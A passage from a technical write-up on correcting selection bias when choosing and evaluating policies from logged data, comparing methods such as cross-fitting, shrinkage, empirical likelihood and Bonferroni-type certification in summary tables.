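| Large (d = 0.8) | Uncorrected | Uncorrected | Uncorrected | Uncorrected |
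| Website tests | Cross-fitting | Shrinkage, or bootstrap with more versions | Empirical likelihood or hybrid | Uncorrected |

No method was best in every case. Cross-fitting removed bias well, but its intervals contained the true value too rarely in small experiments. Some bootstrap methods corrected too much, and their results depended heavily on a setting that is hard to choose in advance. With yes-or-no outcomes and few participants, the intervals from sample splitting and the hybrid method were also too narrow, while those from empirical likelihood contained the true value close to 95% of the time. But the theory for empirical likelihood assumes that the difference between treatments stays fixed as the experiment grows, so it gives less assurance when two treatments are almost tied.

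Choosing the highest estimate from all the data did best on regret. Splitting the data increases regret. With 100 participants, according to the formulas from Berman and colleagues, choosing on half the data raises expected regret by about 50% when d is 0.2 and makes it about six times as large when d is 0.5. The advantage of the highest estimate is less certain with logged data, where some estimates may be much noisier than others.

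The difference between candidates matters relative to its standard error, so the labels "small" and "large" don't carry over directly to a log of 10,000 records. With 100 participants, a d of 0.2 is one standard error of the difference between the treatments, and a d of 0.8 is four. For two independent candidates in the running example, one standard error of the difference is 0.028 and four are 0.113. Most competing policies are probably closer together than 0.113, so an organisation usually can't rely on the uncorrected forecast.

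### Matching the method to the task

The table below groups the main methods by task. It shows how many records each method needs relative to evaluating one policy fixed in advance, for the same margin at δ = 0.05. These figures assume normal errors unless otherwise noted. Every method needs an estimator without systematic error.

| Task | Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Data cost | Suitable use |
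|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a policy | Highest estimate from all the data | Low average regret | Estimates about equally precise | None | Similar candidates that the log covers well |
| Choose a policy | Highest simultaneous lower bound | Probably within twice the best policy's margin | Valid bounds for every candidate | None | Candidates that the log covers unevenly |
| Choose a policy | Repeated random splits | No formal guarantee | Independent trajectories | No data kept aside, but more computing | Choosing a learning algorithm with little data |
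| Forecast its value | Estimate on held-out data | Unbiased for the chosen policy | Independent records | 1.25 with 80% held out, 2 with 50% | Any kind of search |
| Forecast its value | Hybrid method | Almost median-unbiased | Fixed list, nearly normal errors | Small with a clear winner, larger near a tie | A short list, or published estimates only |
| Forecast its value | Shrinkage | Correct on average if the prior is right | A realistic prior | None | Many similar candidates |
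| Forecast its value | Cram | Approximately valid interval for the learned policy | The policy settles down as data grow | Usually less than an 80/20 split | Learning a policy from single decisions |
| Certify an improvement | One test on held-out data | Error at most δ | No leaks from the test data | 1.25 with 80% held out, 2 with 50% | A search without a fixed list |
| Certify an improvement | Bonferroni correction | Error at most δ, for any choice from the list | Complete list fixed in advance | 2.45 for 10 candidates, 4.0 for 100 | Candidates with little correlation |
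| Certify an improvement | Sup-t band | Error approximately at most δ | Jointly normal errors | 2.1 for 100 candidates with correlation 0.9 | Many similar policies |
| Certify an improvement | Fixed-sequence testing | Error at most δ | Order fixed in advance | None for the first candidate | A strong favourite |
| Certify an improvement | Pass-or-fail answers only | Error at most δ | Limit on attempts, stop at the first pass | Same as Bonferroni for the maximum number of attempts | Repeated attempts on the same test data |
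| Certify an improvement | Empirical Bernstein with a union bound | Error at most δ at any sample size | Known limit on the weights | About 9 for 100 candidates with weights up to 100 | Weights too large for a normal approximation |
| Certify an improvement | SNPL | Error at most δ with finite-sample bounds | Fixed list, moderate weights | Depends on the noise and the list | Long lists of promising candidates |
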